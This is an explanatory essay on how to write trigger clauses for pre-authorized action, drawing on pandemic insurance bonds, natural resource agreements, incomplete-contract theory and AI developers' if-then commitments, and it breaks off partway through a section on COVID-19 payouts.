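# Writing trigger conditions for pre-authorized action when the future is surprising

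## What a trigger clause contains and how it can fail

A trigger clause is a provision in a law, contract or company policy that specifies in advance what someone will do if a stated condition is met. The condition is called the trigger, and the measure approved beforehand is called the pre-authorized action. Disaster insurers use such clauses to release money after a storm, wildlife agencies use them to stop hunting when a population shrinks, and AI developers have used them to tighten safeguards once a model can do something dangerous. Drafters have to imagine future events, and the clause has to work even if events differ from what they imagined.

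A trigger clause can be short. *Designing Trigger Mechanisms for Epidemic and Pandemic Financing and Response* (Madhav, Oppenheim and Stefan, 2025), a Center for Global Development working paper, describes a hypothetical fund to help contain outbreaks of Nipah virus in South Asia. The fund pays out when Nipah has killed 20 people.

That line has four parts. The event is what the drafters care about, in this case a Nipah epidemic that money could still help to contain. The indicator is the quantity or finding that somebody checks, here the number of deaths from Nipah. The threshold is the level of the indicator at which the trigger is met, here 20. The action is the payment. The event and the indicator are easy to confuse, and most problems with triggers arise because the indicator doesn't match the event.

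A real fund would need three more parts. The first is someone to confirm that a twentieth person has died of Nipah and not of something resembling it. That usually requires a laboratory test, and Madhav and colleagues point out that laboratories are scarcest in the poor and fragile states that most need the money. Whoever confirms the deaths therefore influences the payout as much as whoever chose the number 20.

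The clause also needs to specify the period over which deaths count and how long the action lasts. In the paper's example, 40 people fall ill and 20 recover. Nineteen die within three weeks, and the last patient dies after another week in the clinic. The fund pays, but the outbreak is over. The investors who put up the capital may call this a mistake, while the government may say that it spent heavily on containment and still has to watch for new cases. A time limit would have settled beforehand whether the fund should pay.

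The last part of a trigger clause is a way to change it. Schultz and Nie (2012), in *Decision-making Triggers, Adaptive Management, and Natural Resources Law and Planning*, describe a 30-year agreement between the US government and Plum Creek, a timber company whose logging affected protected fish. If streams warm by 1°C with the timber harvest, the company must revise its protections along the banks. Some of the trigger values will turn out to be wrong over 30 years, and the agreement lets the company and the federal wildlife agencies jointly tighten or relax some triggers as evidence comes in.

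### Why anyone decides in advance

The most obvious reason to tie payment to a measured threshold is speed. Such a payment can arrive in days or weeks, while ordinary insurance pays only after an assessor has established the loss, which Madhav and colleagues estimate can take months or years. The difference matters a lot in an epidemic, because an outbreak that is cheap to contain in its first month may be impossible to contain in its fourth.

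Slow paperwork causes only part of the delay. *Forecast-based financing* (Coughlan de Perez, van den Hurk and colleagues, 2015) describes the 2011 famine in southern Somalia, which followed eleven months of early warnings. During several months of urgent warnings, donors funded only 47 percent of the humanitarian appeal. Within two months of the famine declaration, funding exceeded the original request. According to the paper, nobody had both the funds and the mandate to act on a probability. Officials are blamed when they act on a warning that comes to nothing, so they wait until they are certain. A procedure adopted beforehand moves that blame from the official to the procedure.

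Once a crisis has begun, the people deciding whether to declare an emergency are also thinking about elections, reputations and the economy. Madhav and colleagues count speed and insulation from these political pressures among the main advantages of a trigger.

Another reason to use triggers is credibility, which matters most where the parties distrust each other. US land agencies like to keep their discretion, and conservation groups suspect that an agency promising to adapt as it learns will do as it pleases. *Decision-Making Triggers in Adaptive Management*, a peer-reviewed study of US federal agencies, concludes that triggers improve certainty that agencies will take particular actions. But a trigger adds rather little credibility if nobody can enforce it. Schultz and Nie report that a court approved a plan for salmon in two Californian river systems because its monitoring, triggers and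 mitigation measures were legally enforceable. They also report that courts have disagreed about whether citizens can enforce the mitigation promises in agencies' formal decisions.

People can also often agree on what to do about a danger while it is still hypothetical and nobody yet knows who will bear the burden. The legal scholar Holly Doremus, whom Schultz and Nie quote, wrote that commitments negotiated early "allow management decisions to precede heated controversies". An opinion piece in Transformer, a publication on AI policy, applies the same idea to AI, where the parties disagree about whether the danger is real at all. Both sides can sign, since sceptics expect the trigger never to fire and worriers expect it to fire soon. The piece also argues that if a legislature starts work only once a model has crossed the line, and the law takes another 24 months, it may arrive too late.

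### Misses, false alarms and basis risk

The event may or may not happen, and the trigger may or may not fire, so there are four possible outcomes. Coughlan de Perez and colleagues set these out in a table for disaster forecasts, and the table also applies to triggers generally.

| | The event happens | The event does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| **The trigger fires** | Hit (a) | False alarm (b) |
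| **The trigger does not fire** | Miss (c) | Correct rejection (d) |

A miss, or false negative, occurs when the event the drafters cared about happens but the trigger does not fire. A false alarm, or false positive, occurs when the trigger fires although that event has not happened. In 1995 the Netherlands evacuated about 200,000 people from behind dykes that then held, which was a false alarm (top right cell). Somalia in 2011 was a miss (bottom left cell), since no early action on any scale preceded the famine.

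Basis risk is the chance that a trigger fires without the harm it stands for, or that the harm occurs without the trigger firing. The term comes from insurance, where investors lose money after a false alarm and the insured goes uncompensated after a miss. Each side therefore bargains over the threshold with a different error in mind. Lowering the threshold generally turns some misses into hits and some correct rejections into false alarms, so with a given indicator, protecting one side more means protecting the other less, though a better indicator can help both.

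Coughlan de Perez and colleagues use the correct alarm ratio, a/(a + b), to measure how often an alarm is right. In a British trial of warnings for surface flooding, 9 of 36 advisories preceded an actual flood in the areas studied, a ratio of 25 percent. Emergency responders had said that below 70 percent they could do little more than raise awareness. The ratio is useful for deciding how drastic the action should be, but it leaves out c, the number of missed disasters. A trigger that fired once in thirty years, correctly, scores 100 percent even if it missed nine other disasters.

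The standard of proof also shifts outcomes between the cells. Plum Creek's stream trigger requires a statistically significant rise in temperature, so missing data have the same effect as data showing no warming. The Pacific Rivers Council, a conservation group, objected that the plan asked scientists to demonstrate a harmful trend in a noisy system from a small sample before anyone had to act.

The "event" in the table's columns is the one the drafters cared about, which may not be the one they wrote down. A trigger judged strictly by its own text almost never errs. If a fund pays nothing during a deadly outbreak that falls outside its terms, its lawyers will record a correct rejection and the patients a miss. Both can be right because they define the event differently.

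### Four ways to fail

A trigger can be too narrow to cover what happens. The World Bank's pandemic bonds were built for epidemics that spread across several countries, so they paid nothing for the Ebola epidemic of 2018 to 2020, which stayed almost entirely inside the Democratic Republic of the Congo. This is an example of scenario misspecification, in which the drafters base a trigger on a picture of the future that leaves out or distorts what later happens.

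A trigger can also be too vague to bind anyone. A plan for salmon on the Columbia River, as Schultz and Nie summarize it, calls for "rapid response actions" after a "significant decline" in the natural abundance of the fish, so people can argue at length about what counts as significant. Vagueness in the action has the same effect. Plum Creek promised to fence all of its badly damaged stream reaches by the ninth year. If it had fenced less than half by the sixth year, a trigger required it to fence faster so as to finish by the ninth, which it had already promised to do.

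Even when a trigger is clear, the people it constrains may stop just short of it. On a Wyoming gas field, a 15 percent fall in the mule deer population obliges the federal land agency to choose a response from a list that includes buying out leases, but a 14 percent fall does not oblige it to act. The incentive can also run the other way. Madhav and colleagues worry that governments might apply disease controls half-heartedly because failure would release money. The direction depends on whether the triggered action benefits or burdens the people who can influence the trigger. With laws that restrict powerful actors, the usual problem is that those actors stay just below the threshold.

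The fourth possibility is that the clause fires on the wrong event. Lassa fever circulates constantly in parts of West Africa, and much of it goes undetected. A large enough fund for Lassa epidemics could lead a government to test more people, find more of the background infections, and cross the threshold in an ordinary year. In the table this is a false alarm, but it is a troubling kind because the indicator is accurate and everyone has behaved well. The fund's designers would want better testing, but they set the threshold when there was less of it.

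### The if-then commitment

In AI policy, this idea is called an if-then commitment. Karnofsky (2024) wrote a primer on it, *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, and credits the term to an earlier paper. AI companies first published policies of this kind in late 2023, and Karnofsky had helped develop the idea that year with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. He discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic and, through her, has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

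A trigger clause requires safeguards Y if an AI model has capability X. If the safeguards are not ready, the developer delays deployment, or further development, until they are. Karnofsky calls capability X a tripwire. In his example, a model could advise a malicious amateur well enough to give that person a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. Notionally, a substantial chance is more than 10 percent, and the amateur has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise. The developer may then deploy the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to extract such advice. The developer must also store the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, where terrorists would be highly unlikely to get them. A developer that cannot do both should neither deploy the model nor keep it.

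This clause has the same parts as the Nipah clause, but the gap between event and indicator is much wider. Giving amateurs the model and seeing whether they produce a weapon would settle the matter, but nobody can run that experiment. Developers instead set the model easier tasks, such as questions about biology. Failing these suggests that the model is far from being able to help amateurs produce a weapon, but a model that passes may or may not be able to. Karnofsky proposes a buffer, so that the safeguards are required once tests show that the model is near the tripwire. He deliberately accepts more false alarms in exchange for fewer misses.

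Karnofsky also allows for an escape clause, which lets the bound party depart from the commitment under stated conditions. For example, a company might reserve the right to stop complying if a rival without such a commitment is close to building more capable models. By September 2024, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published relatively detailed frameworks along these lines, all with some provision for pausing, and sixteen companies had said they would have something similar by early 2025. Anthropic has since rewritten its framework. Karnofsky regarded all of this as prototyping, and thought voluntary promises would not hold for long against large commercial opportunities unless regulation backed them.

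He acknowledged that the risks that matter most may turn out to be ones "that no one has thought of yet", and that commitments written in 2024 might come to look irrelevant. His partial answer was that many different dangers call for the same safeguards, so strong security for model weights would help even against a threat nobody had listed. That seems right, but an if-then commitment requires the security only when a listed capability appears. If an unlisted danger arrives first, the safeguards will be in place only if the developer happened to build them early.

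### What makes a good trigger, and what that costs

Madhav and colleagues say a trigger should meet five criteria. It should be simple enough that the parties have an intuitive sense of when it will fire. It should be transparent, meaning that everyone involved can see the same data and repeat the calculation. It should be objective, based on factors that people can measure reliably and consistently. It should be verifiable, so that someone independent can confirm whether the conditions hold. Finally, the parties should agree on it beforehand, to avoid confusion and delay while they assess whether it has fired.

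These five tests guard well against vagueness and later disputes, but they do much less about the other failures. Simplicity and transparency show a constrained party exactly where the line is, so it can deliberately stop just below it. All five tests also make it harder to cover surprises. People can measure a thing reliably when they have measured it before. To calibrate a threshold, designers want enough historical data to know what a normal year looks like, and a wholly novel pathogen has none. Insurers sometimes exclude hazards that the design did not account for, which is sensible pricing but guarantees that the trigger will miss those hazards if they occur. For example, a trigger of twenty laboratory-confirmed Nipah deaths could pass all five tests, but deaths from an unknown virus would not count towards it, however many there were.

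A trigger can also favor wider coverage over predictability. In 2024, Gavi, the international vaccine alliance, set up a fund of up to $500 million that relies on the World Health Organization's emergency declarations and outbreak grades, with a Gavi committee making the final decision. The fund is not tied to a single pathogen, so it can cover a new one. But the declarations depend on expert and political judgment, and Madhav and colleagues cite research finding that the criteria behind them have not been applied consistently. They warn that this wider coverage may leave countries unable to tell beforehand which outbreaks will qualify.

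## Deciding what to fix in advance and what to leave open

Before writing a trigger, a drafter has to decide which future events need one. Nobody can cover everything, so statutes, contracts and company policies are all what economists call incomplete contracts, meaning agreements that don't specify what to do in every situation that may arise. Economists have studied these since the 1980s, mostly in the context of buyers and sellers, and only some of the theory applies well to public commitments.

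*Rigidity, Discretion, and the Costs of Writing Contracts* (Battigalli and Maggi, 2002) assumes that every detail adds to the cost of writing a contract, whether it describes the state of the world or what somebody must do. To reduce this cost, the parties may accept some rigidity, meaning that an obligation stays the same even when circumstances change in a way that matters. They may also leave some discretion by specifying behavior loosely enough that the actor has a choice. The best contract can be rigid in some places and leave discretion in others.

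*Contracting over Time when Writing is Costly*, an earlier working paper by Battigalli and Maggi (2000), illustrates the logic with airport security. A principal wants a guard to search a bag if and only if the bag is red. Writing "search the bag" costs c, and so does writing "the bag is red". A contingent clause (search if red) therefore costs 2c, a flat instruction (always search) costs c, and leaving the instruction out costs nothing. The guard's interests are opposed to the principal's, so he does the wrong thing wherever the contract leaves him free to choose.

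Their model covers many periods, but a single-period version shows the trade-off. Let S be the value of getting the task right, net of the burden on the guard, and let p be the probability that the bag is red, with p above one half. The contingent clause is worth S − 2c, the flat instruction pS − c, and silence 0. Silence is best when S is below c/p, the contingent clause is best when S exceeds c/(1 − p), and the flat instruction is best in between. If p is 0.9 and c is 1, a task worth less than about 1.1 should be left out, and a condition should be added only if the task is worth more than 10.

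The same arithmetic applies to choosing which events get a trigger. In an invented example, a city is writing an emergency plan for its water supply. Losses and costs are in millions, and probabilities are for the life of the plan. Covering an event costs 0.8 in legal work, expert advice and hearings, and ensures that the city responds correctly and avoids the loss.

| Event | Probability | Loss if the default response is wrong | Expected loss avoided | Gain after drafting cost |
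|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drought | 0.20 | 10 | 2.0 | +1.2 |
| Treatment plant failure | 0.05 | 20 | 1.0 | +0.2 |
| Deliberate contamination | 0.01 | 50 | 0.5 | −0.3 |

The city's plan covers drought and plant failure but leaves out contamination, the worst of the three. This is correct on the numbers given, but contamination would be worth including if its probability were 1.6 percent instead of 1 percent, and nobody can estimate the frequency of deliberate poisoning that precisely. The calculation also treats a loss of 50 as only five times as bad as a loss of 10. If a loss of 50 would ruin the city, contamination should count for more than it does in the table.

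Most of the 0.8 cost is the effort of thinking through contingencies. *Cognition and Incomplete Contracts* (Tirole, 2008) models parties for whom imagining contingencies and working out their implications takes effort, so they use rules of thumb and leave gaps. Some events can't be fully described however much effort the parties make. *Undescribable Events* (Al-Najjar, Anderlini and Felli, 2003) studies contingencies whose consequences and probabilities everyone understands, but every description of them leaves out features that matter to the parties.

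The amount of drafting work also depends on whether the drafter can treat each feature of a situation separately. If ten yes-or-no facts matter and each calls for its own response, ten conditions and ten instructions cover everything. But if the right response depends on how all ten facts combine, the drafter has to describe a response to each of 1,024 combinations. Emergencies are often like this. For example, the right response to a plant failure may be different during a drought.

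### Writing it now or settling it later

A city that leaves contamination out of its plan can still decide what to do when it happens. Battigalli and Maggi (2008), in *Costly contracting in a long-term relationship*, compare writing a contingent clause once with rewriting a simple clause whenever circumstances change. Let x be the chance that circumstances change from one year to the next, and δ the weight the parties put on next year relative to this one. If changes in either direction are equally likely, the contingent clause is cheaper when the cost of describing the event is less than δx/(1 − δ) times the cost of rewriting the response.

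With δ at 0.9 and a 30 percent chance of change, the multiple is 2.7, so the contingent clause is worth writing even if the event is quite hard to describe. With a 2 percent chance, the multiple is 0.18, and the parties should usually wait. World trade rules may be a real example of waiting, since countries agree on flat tariff limits and negotiate exceptions when the limits become too burdensome.

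The parties may also start with a flat clause and permanently replace it with a contingent one the first time it fails them. Battigalli and Maggi cite research on natural gas supply contracts in the United States, many of which gained contingent clauses over time. Learning this way is sensible for events that recur and do limited damage, but not for events the parties may not survive.

All of this assumes that the parties can rewrite the contract after seeing what has happened but before anyone has to act. Battigalli and Maggi acknowledge that this assumption "stacks the deck" against contingent clauses, and that the case for writing terms in advance is stronger without it. In an emergency there is often no time to rewrite, as in Somalia in 2011, when donors took months to respond to urgent warnings.

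So the table should count only the loss that builds up before anyone can correct a wrong response. That could reverse the ranking, which drought currently heads. Contaminated water can kill people within a day, while a drought develops over a season, which gives a competent council time to debate it. Drought may therefore be the event that the city can most safely leave open.

### Whether events need describing at all

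Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, question whether drafters need to describe events in advance. People care about events because of what they gain or lose from them. If the parties can put probabilities on their gains and losses, they can write the contract in terms of those and fill in the physical details afterwards. Under certain conditions, being unable to describe the events in advance then leaves them no worse off.

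The difficulty is getting people to report their gains and losses honestly. Maskin (2002), in *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts*, describes a procedure for this. In an illustration with invented numbers, a seller is developing a good that neither party can yet describe. Once it exists, both know it is worth 10 to the buyer, but a court cannot check this. The price rises with the value the buyer announces, so the buyer is tempted to announce only 6.

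The seller may challenge the announcement. The buyer then pays a fine, and the seller offers a choice between the good at a price of 8 and no trade. A buyer who really valued the good at 6 would refuse to pay 8, but this buyer accepts, which reveals the lie. If a buyer refuses, the challenge fails and the seller pays twice the fine. The seller therefore has a reason to challenge only liars, and the buyer does best by telling the truth. A similar challenge keeps the seller honest about costs.

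Oliver Hart and John Moore, in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999), and Ilya Segal, in a paper of the same year, defended the view that contracts really are incomplete. Their arguments, as Maskin explains them, rest on renegotiation. If the seller's penalty for a failed challenge went to the buyer, the buyer would refuse the good just to collect the penalty, so it must go to an outsider. But when the penalty comes due, both parties would rather cancel it and split the money between themselves. A buyer who expects a share therefore still has a reason to make an honest challenge fail. In these models, when the number of possible situations is vast, the parties do no better with such procedures than with no contract at all.

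Maskin's solution is a lottery. A seller whose challenge fails has an even chance of paying the buyer a large sum or receiving the same sum from the buyer. A risk-averse seller wants to avoid this gamble, but the buyer gains nothing from it on average and so has no reason to provoke it. If a computer draws the result as soon as the challenge fails, the parties have no time to cancel the lottery.

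The dispute is about assumptions. Maskin and Tirole assume that the parties can forecast their payoffs and that both learn what has happened. They also assume that the contract can treat alike any two situations that differ only in ways irrelevant to the parties' preferences, and that the parties either can rule out renegotiation or are at least slightly risk averse. The replies require parties who cannot rule out renegotiation, are risk neutral, and face very many possible situations. Maskin concedes that forecasting payoffs may be too much to expect of real people.

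### Citizens and a government as the parties

Most of the assumptions behind Maskin and Tirole's result look doubtful when the contract is a statute that authorizes emergency action. Citizens can say which outcomes they fear but cannot put probabilities on their losses from a danger nobody has seen before. They often know less than the government about what is happening, so they cannot tell when to challenge it. (Maskin and Tirole conjecture that their result extends to parties with unequal knowledge but do not prove it.) A fine on the government would also punish citizens, who would pay it through their taxes.

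Renegotiation is also easier for a legislature, which can usually amend a statute by majority vote without the consent of everyone who will bear the result, whereas in the models both sides must agree to change the contract. The procedure would still work if the parties were risk averse, as citizens presumably are, but it would require a lottery, and no parliament is going to settle a dispute over emergency powers that way. Maskin presented the procedure for teaching purposes and did not claim that people use anything like it in practice.

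The sceptical result doesn't fully apply to public authorizations either. In those models, a contract adds nothing because the parties can still bargain once they know the situation. A legislature passes an emergency statute because it expects to have too little time to bargain then. So neither side of the dispute settles how much detail a public authorization should contain.

### Consequences instead of causes

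A drafter can still use Maskin and Tirole's basic idea by writing a trigger that refers to what an event does to people instead of what the event is. Their models need announcements and fines because no court can observe the parties' gains and losses. A drafter can do without both if people can measure the consequence.

A trigger of twenty deaths from Nipah virus is defined by a cause. Broadening it to twenty deaths from any severe infection that spreads between people would define it mostly by a consequence, so deaths from a virus nobody had identified would also count.

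The drawback of a consequence trigger is that it fires only after some of the harm has occurred. In the water example, the city could replace its two clauses with one that applies whenever a set number of homes lose safe water. Suppose this clause also costs 0.8 to draft and the same response, such as trucking in water, suits all three events. The clause covers expected losses of 3.5, but acting late avoids only a share of them. Naming drought and plant failure gains 1.4 after drafting costs, so the single clause does better if late action avoids more than about 63 percent of the loss. The required share would be lower if the city also counted events missing from the table, since the clause would cover those too.

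A consequence trigger is nearly useless for a disaster that does nearly all its damage at once, because almost no damage is left to prevent when the trigger fires. Karnofsky's tripwire for AI models refers to a cause, namely whether a model could help an amateur make a catastrophic weapon. A trigger based on deaths from such a weapon would fire after the attack. Drafters can sometimes choose an earlier consequence, such as a failed attack or a near miss, but there may not be one.

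If the action imposes a burden, the consequences also have to be attributed to someone. In *Contractibility Design*, Corrao, Flynn and Sastry (2025) point out that a party to a commercial contract typically cannot establish a breach merely by claiming a loss, but has to prove the conduct behind it. A clause that sends relief to a flooded town can be triggered by the damage alone, while a clause that restricts a company because its product caused harm needs evidence linking the product to the harm, which takes longer to collect.

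### Who decides where the text is silent

No drafter can cover every event. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued in 1986 that when a contract doesn't cover an event, what matters is who has the right to decide. They called this the residual right of control and identified it with ownership. Suppose a power station buys coal from a mine and unexpectedly needs a different grade, which the contract doesn't mention. The mine's owner decides whether to supply it and can charge for agreeing, unless the power station owns the mine, in which case its own managers decide. A party that expects the other to have this power over it will also invest less in the relationship beforehand.

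An omission in public law tends to favor whoever can proceed without permission. A company may generally do whatever no law forbids, while a government agency generally needs a legal basis for what it does. If a statute on AI fails to mention a danger, the developer keeps the residual authority, meaning the power to decide in situations the text does not cover. But an agency facing a danger that its emergency powers statute omits may be unable to act until the legislature meets.

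This changes the advice for the water plan. Leaving out contamination saves the city 0.3, but that is worthwhile only if somebody competent is allowed to act when contamination happens. If nobody is, the city has chosen the default response for its worst emergency. At this stage, it matters more that the drafter has chosen someone than whether that person is a mayor, an engineer or a judge.

### When a longer list makes things worse

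Listing more events can do harm even if drafting is free. In *More is Less*, Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart (2023) argue that events in the contract become reference points when the parties quarrel about events outside it. In their model, a party that gets less than it feels entitled to will perform grudgingly, which hurts the other party.

In an invented case built on their model, a buyer sometimes needs an extra part for a machine, and the contract lists an event in which the seller must supply it for a flat charge of 22. The event covers two situations. The part costs the seller 10 in one and 30 in the other, and in both it is worth 4 more to the buyer than it costs the seller. Then something unlisted happens, and the buyer needs a part that costs the seller 50 and is worth 60 to the buyer.

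If the contract had listed nothing, and both parties thought an even split was fair, they would have settled on 55. Now the seller feels entitled to the full 60, because the flat charge would have given a profit of 12 in the cheap situation. The buyer feels entitled to pay only 50, because the seller would have lost 8 in the expensive one. Even if they settle on 55, both will feel cheated.

Listing an event does the most damage when the event is unlikely and covers very different situations. If the situations are nearly identical, listing it usually helps, though even a precise event can cause trouble when it involves much more money than the unlisted one. If the parties already disagree completely about what is fair, an extra reference point can hardly make things worse, so they should list whatever they can. Developers and critics of AI are probably closer to complete disagreement than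 to a shared view of fairness, which weakens the argument for short lists in AI policy. Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart admit that they have no very good answer to the question of who would share a view of fairness, and they leave courts out of the model.

A court may have to decide whether a list of events excludes the ones it omits. Suppose a contract excuses the seller in one situation, and a similar but unlisted situation arises. The seller can argue that the similarity should excuse her too. The buyer can argue that by mentioning only the first situation, the parties meant to exclude the second. Opponents could use the buyer's argument against an agency that wants to use a list of known diseases to respond to a new one. A drafter can weaken that argument by stating that the listed events are examples and that leaving an event out doesn't imply it is excluded.

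General wording may also help. Buyers of companies often reserve the right to withdraw after a "material adverse change" without defining it. On Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart's account, such a phrase gives the parties a neutral starting point, while a list of specific changes would give each side a basis for argument. The drawback is vagueness, which made the Columbia River salmon plan so hard to enforce.

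### Why real clauses come out rigid or vague

Moszoro, Spiller and Stolorz find in *Rigidity of Public Contracts* that public contracts are more rigid than private ones. A likely reason is that officials who use discretion invite accusations of favoritism from rivals and losing bidders, and following a fixed clause gives them a defense. A clause that protects officials doesn't necessarily serve the public better, so when an agency asks for a fixed obligation, a drafter should find out whether it is meant to protect officials or serve the public.

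Vague phrases such as "best efforts" and "reasonable care" are also common, even in billion-dollar contracts whose parties can afford plenty of lawyers. In a working paper, Corrao and colleagues offer an explanation that separates the cost of drafting distinctions beforehand from the cost of proving afterwards what somebody did. Even a small drafting cost makes the best contract coarse, so that it distinguishes only a limited number of cases, while proof costs alone don't have this effect even when they are large.

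As a contract draws finer distinctions, the benefit of each new one falls faster than the cost of drafting it. Suppose a contract treats a range of actions alike, and a drafter considers splitting the range in two. If the range has width t, the benefit of splitting it is proportional to t³ and the drafting cost to t². Halving the range cuts the benefit to an eighth but the cost only to a quarter, so at some point another distinction isn't worth drafting. Corrao and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the number of distinctions, which does not rise with the stakes.

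The model concerns a principal and an agent with private information, and its distinctions are between the agent's actions, so it applies more directly to the action in a trigger clause than to the event that triggers it. Within those limits, it gives little reason to expect that high stakes will make a clause precise. A legislature is more likely to get a precise clause when precision takes little work, for instance because it can borrow a definition from another legislature.

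## Defining which events count

A clause that covers epidemics has to specify which ones count. Madhav and colleagues call this the event definition. It can be a closed list, which covers only the events it names, or a general description, such as "any severe infection that spreads between people", which covers whatever fits it. A drafter can also combine the two, as in "Ebola, Marburg, Lassa fever and any similar disease".

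The choice between a closed list and a general description matters most for events nobody thought of. A closed list leaves them out, while a general description includes them unless an exclusion applies. The choice therefore also determines who bears the risk of a surprise. In disaster finance, a closed list leaves that risk with the people hit by the disaster, while a general description passes it to whoever provided the money.

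A closed list can still cover some surprises if it names groups instead of individual diseases. The pandemic bonds that the World Bank (2017) sold listed the whole coronavirus family, so they covered COVID-19, which was unknown when the terms were written. But the list left out Zika, which was spreading through the Americas when the World Bank announced the scheme, as Medical Xpress (2016) reported.

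Courts often read general words added to a list as covering only things of the same kind as those listed, so the words may broaden the list less than the drafter hopes. A trigger that lists "Ebola, Marburg, Lassa or any similar disease" might not cover a new respiratory virus, because the three named diseases are all haemorrhagic fevers. A more varied list makes this narrow reading less likely.

When a trigger uses a general description, somebody has to decide whether an event fits, and drafters often leave that decision to a health authority. The emergency procedures of the Pandemic Fund (2025), an international fund that helps poorer countries prepare for epidemics, rely mainly on the World Health Organization (WHO) declaring an international emergency, so nobody has to check whether a disease is on a list. In May 2026, WHO declared an emergency over an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, a relative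 of Ebola with no vaccine or treatment. The fund then approved grants, according to allAfrica (2026).

The drawback is that the authority knows money depends on its decision. Madhav and colleagues warn that this could make officials more or less willing to declare an emergency, especially if their own agency would receive some of the money. The concern is realistic for WHO, which declares emergencies and receives funds to respond to them.

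### Exclusions, borders and linked events

A general description usually needs exclusions. For epidemics, Madhav and colleagues mention excluding outbreaks already under way, biological attacks, and accidental releases of pathogens that people have made or altered. Some insurers also exclude pandemic influenza, because it could cause enormous losses everywhere at once.

An emergency clause that excludes events because of their origin is risky. Laboratories can identify a new virus within days or weeks, but people may argue for years about where it came from, as they have with COVID-19. If payment depends on first ruling out a laboratory accident, it may arrive too late to help.

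An exclusion can also remove the event that made people want the clause. Alloway (2020), in *Why World Bank’s Controversial Pandemic Bonds Didn’t Function as Hoped*, quotes an investor in the bonds as saying that his firm would probably have bought a new series if it had excluded COVID-19.

The definition also needs a geographic scope, which sets where harm must occur to count and who can receive the money. Under the pandemic bonds' terms for coronaviruses, deaths counted in any country eligible to borrow from the World Bank, including China, but only the poorest countries could receive money. Madhav and colleagues describe clauses that define the area by a shape drawn on a map instead of by national borders, which may suit a disease that spreads through a border region.

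Drafters also have to decide whether linked incidents are one event or several. The two plane strikes on the World Trade Center on 11 September 2001 led to extensive litigation over whether they were one event or two. The same question arises when a virus mutates during an epidemic. Suppose a fund pays $10 million for each outbreak that kills at least 250 people, and two variants of a virus kill 200 people each. The fund pays $10 million if the variants count as one outbreak and nothing if they count as two. But if each variant kills 300 people, counting them separately doubles the payment.

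A good time to agree on a reading is before anything has happened, when neither side can be sure which reading will favor it. Existing practice may help. For example, health authorities typically declare an Ebola outbreak over after 42 days without a new linked case, and a contract can use the same rule to decide when one event ends.

### Writing the trigger for the last crisis

Madhav and colleagues warn against recency bias, which here means building a trigger for the crisis that has just happened. The next crisis may differ in a feature that the drafters took for granted. The bias is understandable because the last crisis usually prompts the drafting and supplies much of the data.

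The World Bank created the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility, which the pandemic bonds helped to fund, in response to the Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016. That epidemic killed more than 11,000 people, nearly all of them in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone, and foreign money was slow to arrive. Jim Yong Kim, then the bank's president, said in 2016 that if the facility had existed in mid-2014, "the Ebola outbreak would have looked very different".

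The facility's insurance was worth up to $425 million. Investors bought $320 million of three-year bonds, which paid high interest but allowed the World Bank to keep some or all of the investors' money if an epidemic met certain conditions. The other $105 million came from swaps, contracts in which the other party received a premium and agreed to pay out under the same conditions. Donors covered the interest and premiums.

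The bonds and swaps came in two classes. Class A covered new influenza viruses and coronaviruses. Class B also covered coronaviruses, along with Lassa fever, Rift Valley fever, Crimean-Congo haemorrhagic fever and filoviruses, the family that includes Ebola and Marburg.

For Ebola, the payment rose in steps with the number of confirmed deaths. Erikson (2019), in *Global health futures?*, gives the amounts as $45 million at 250 deaths, 60 percent of the maximum at 750, and the full $150 million at 2,500. Two countries also had to have at least 20 deaths each, and the epidemic had to be growing at a rate set by a formula. The insurance paid nothing unless all these conditions were met.

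The list of diseases doesn't show much recency bias. Madhav and colleagues note that it included pathogens, such as Rift Valley fever virus, that had not yet caused a large-scale public health emergency. But the event that Class B was meant to cover, a deadly epidemic in several countries, closely resembled the West African Ebola epidemic. An analysis published by the London School of Economics found that only two outbreaks since 2006 would have triggered the insurance, Rift Valley fever in 2006 and the West African Ebola epidemic itself.

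Madhav and colleagues recommend scenario planning and large sets of simulated epidemics to counter recency bias. A simpler check is to change one feature of the last crisis at a time. If Ebola had killed 11,000 people in 2014 without leaving Guinea, the insurance would have paid nothing. Anyone who tested the draft terms against that example could have asked whether the World Bank intended that result.

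### Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo

In August 2018, an Ebola epidemic began in the east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. By December, WHO had reported 296 deaths, enough to meet the death threshold for the first insurance payment. *Ebola deaths pass pandemic cat bond trigger*, an article in the catastrophe bond trade publication Artemis, explained that no payment was due because the disease had not spread to another country.

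When the virus reached Uganda in June 2019, the death toll was almost 1,400, well past the second step. But the terms required 20 deaths in Uganda, which recorded only four, all in a family that had crossed the border to seek treatment. The epidemic eventually killed almost 2,300 people, enough to release $90 million if the death count had been the only condition. The growth condition may also have prevented a payout, since Alloway reports that the epidemic spread neither far enough nor fast enough to qualify.

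The requirement for 20 deaths in a second country was precise, but people still found it confusing. Alloway reports that investors asked whether bodies carried over the border would count. The Artemis article omits the 20-death requirement and describes a payout as likely if the disease reaches a neighboring country. Erikson describes the condition as cases in two bordering countries, or in eight countries that don't border each other.

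Congo did receive money from the facility's cash window, a separate fund financed by donors. The World Bank's *First-ever insurance and pandemic bonds will save lives and protect economies* (2016) had presented the cash window as a complement to the insurance, and it could pay for outbreaks that did not qualify for the insurance. A steering body decided how to spend the money, and only its donor government members could vote. According to the World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020), the cash window paid $11.4 million for a smaller Ebola outbreak in Congo earlier in 2018 and $50 million in 2019 for the large epidemic.

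In one case, the steering body approved up to $20 million within three days of the Congolese government's request, according to a press release on ReliefWeb. The automatic insurance never paid, even though the usual argument for automatic triggers is that committees are slow. But the steering body had much less money to spend, and no country could be sure beforehand that it would approve a request.

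### COVID-19 and the payout

The bonds covered COVID-19, but they paid out slowly. Artemis' *IBRD CAR 111-112*, a running record of the bonds, shows that by late February 2020 China had more than 2,700 deaths and Iran's government had reported 26, so the conditions on deaths and spread were met or nearly met, depending on when WHO confirmed the Iranian figure.

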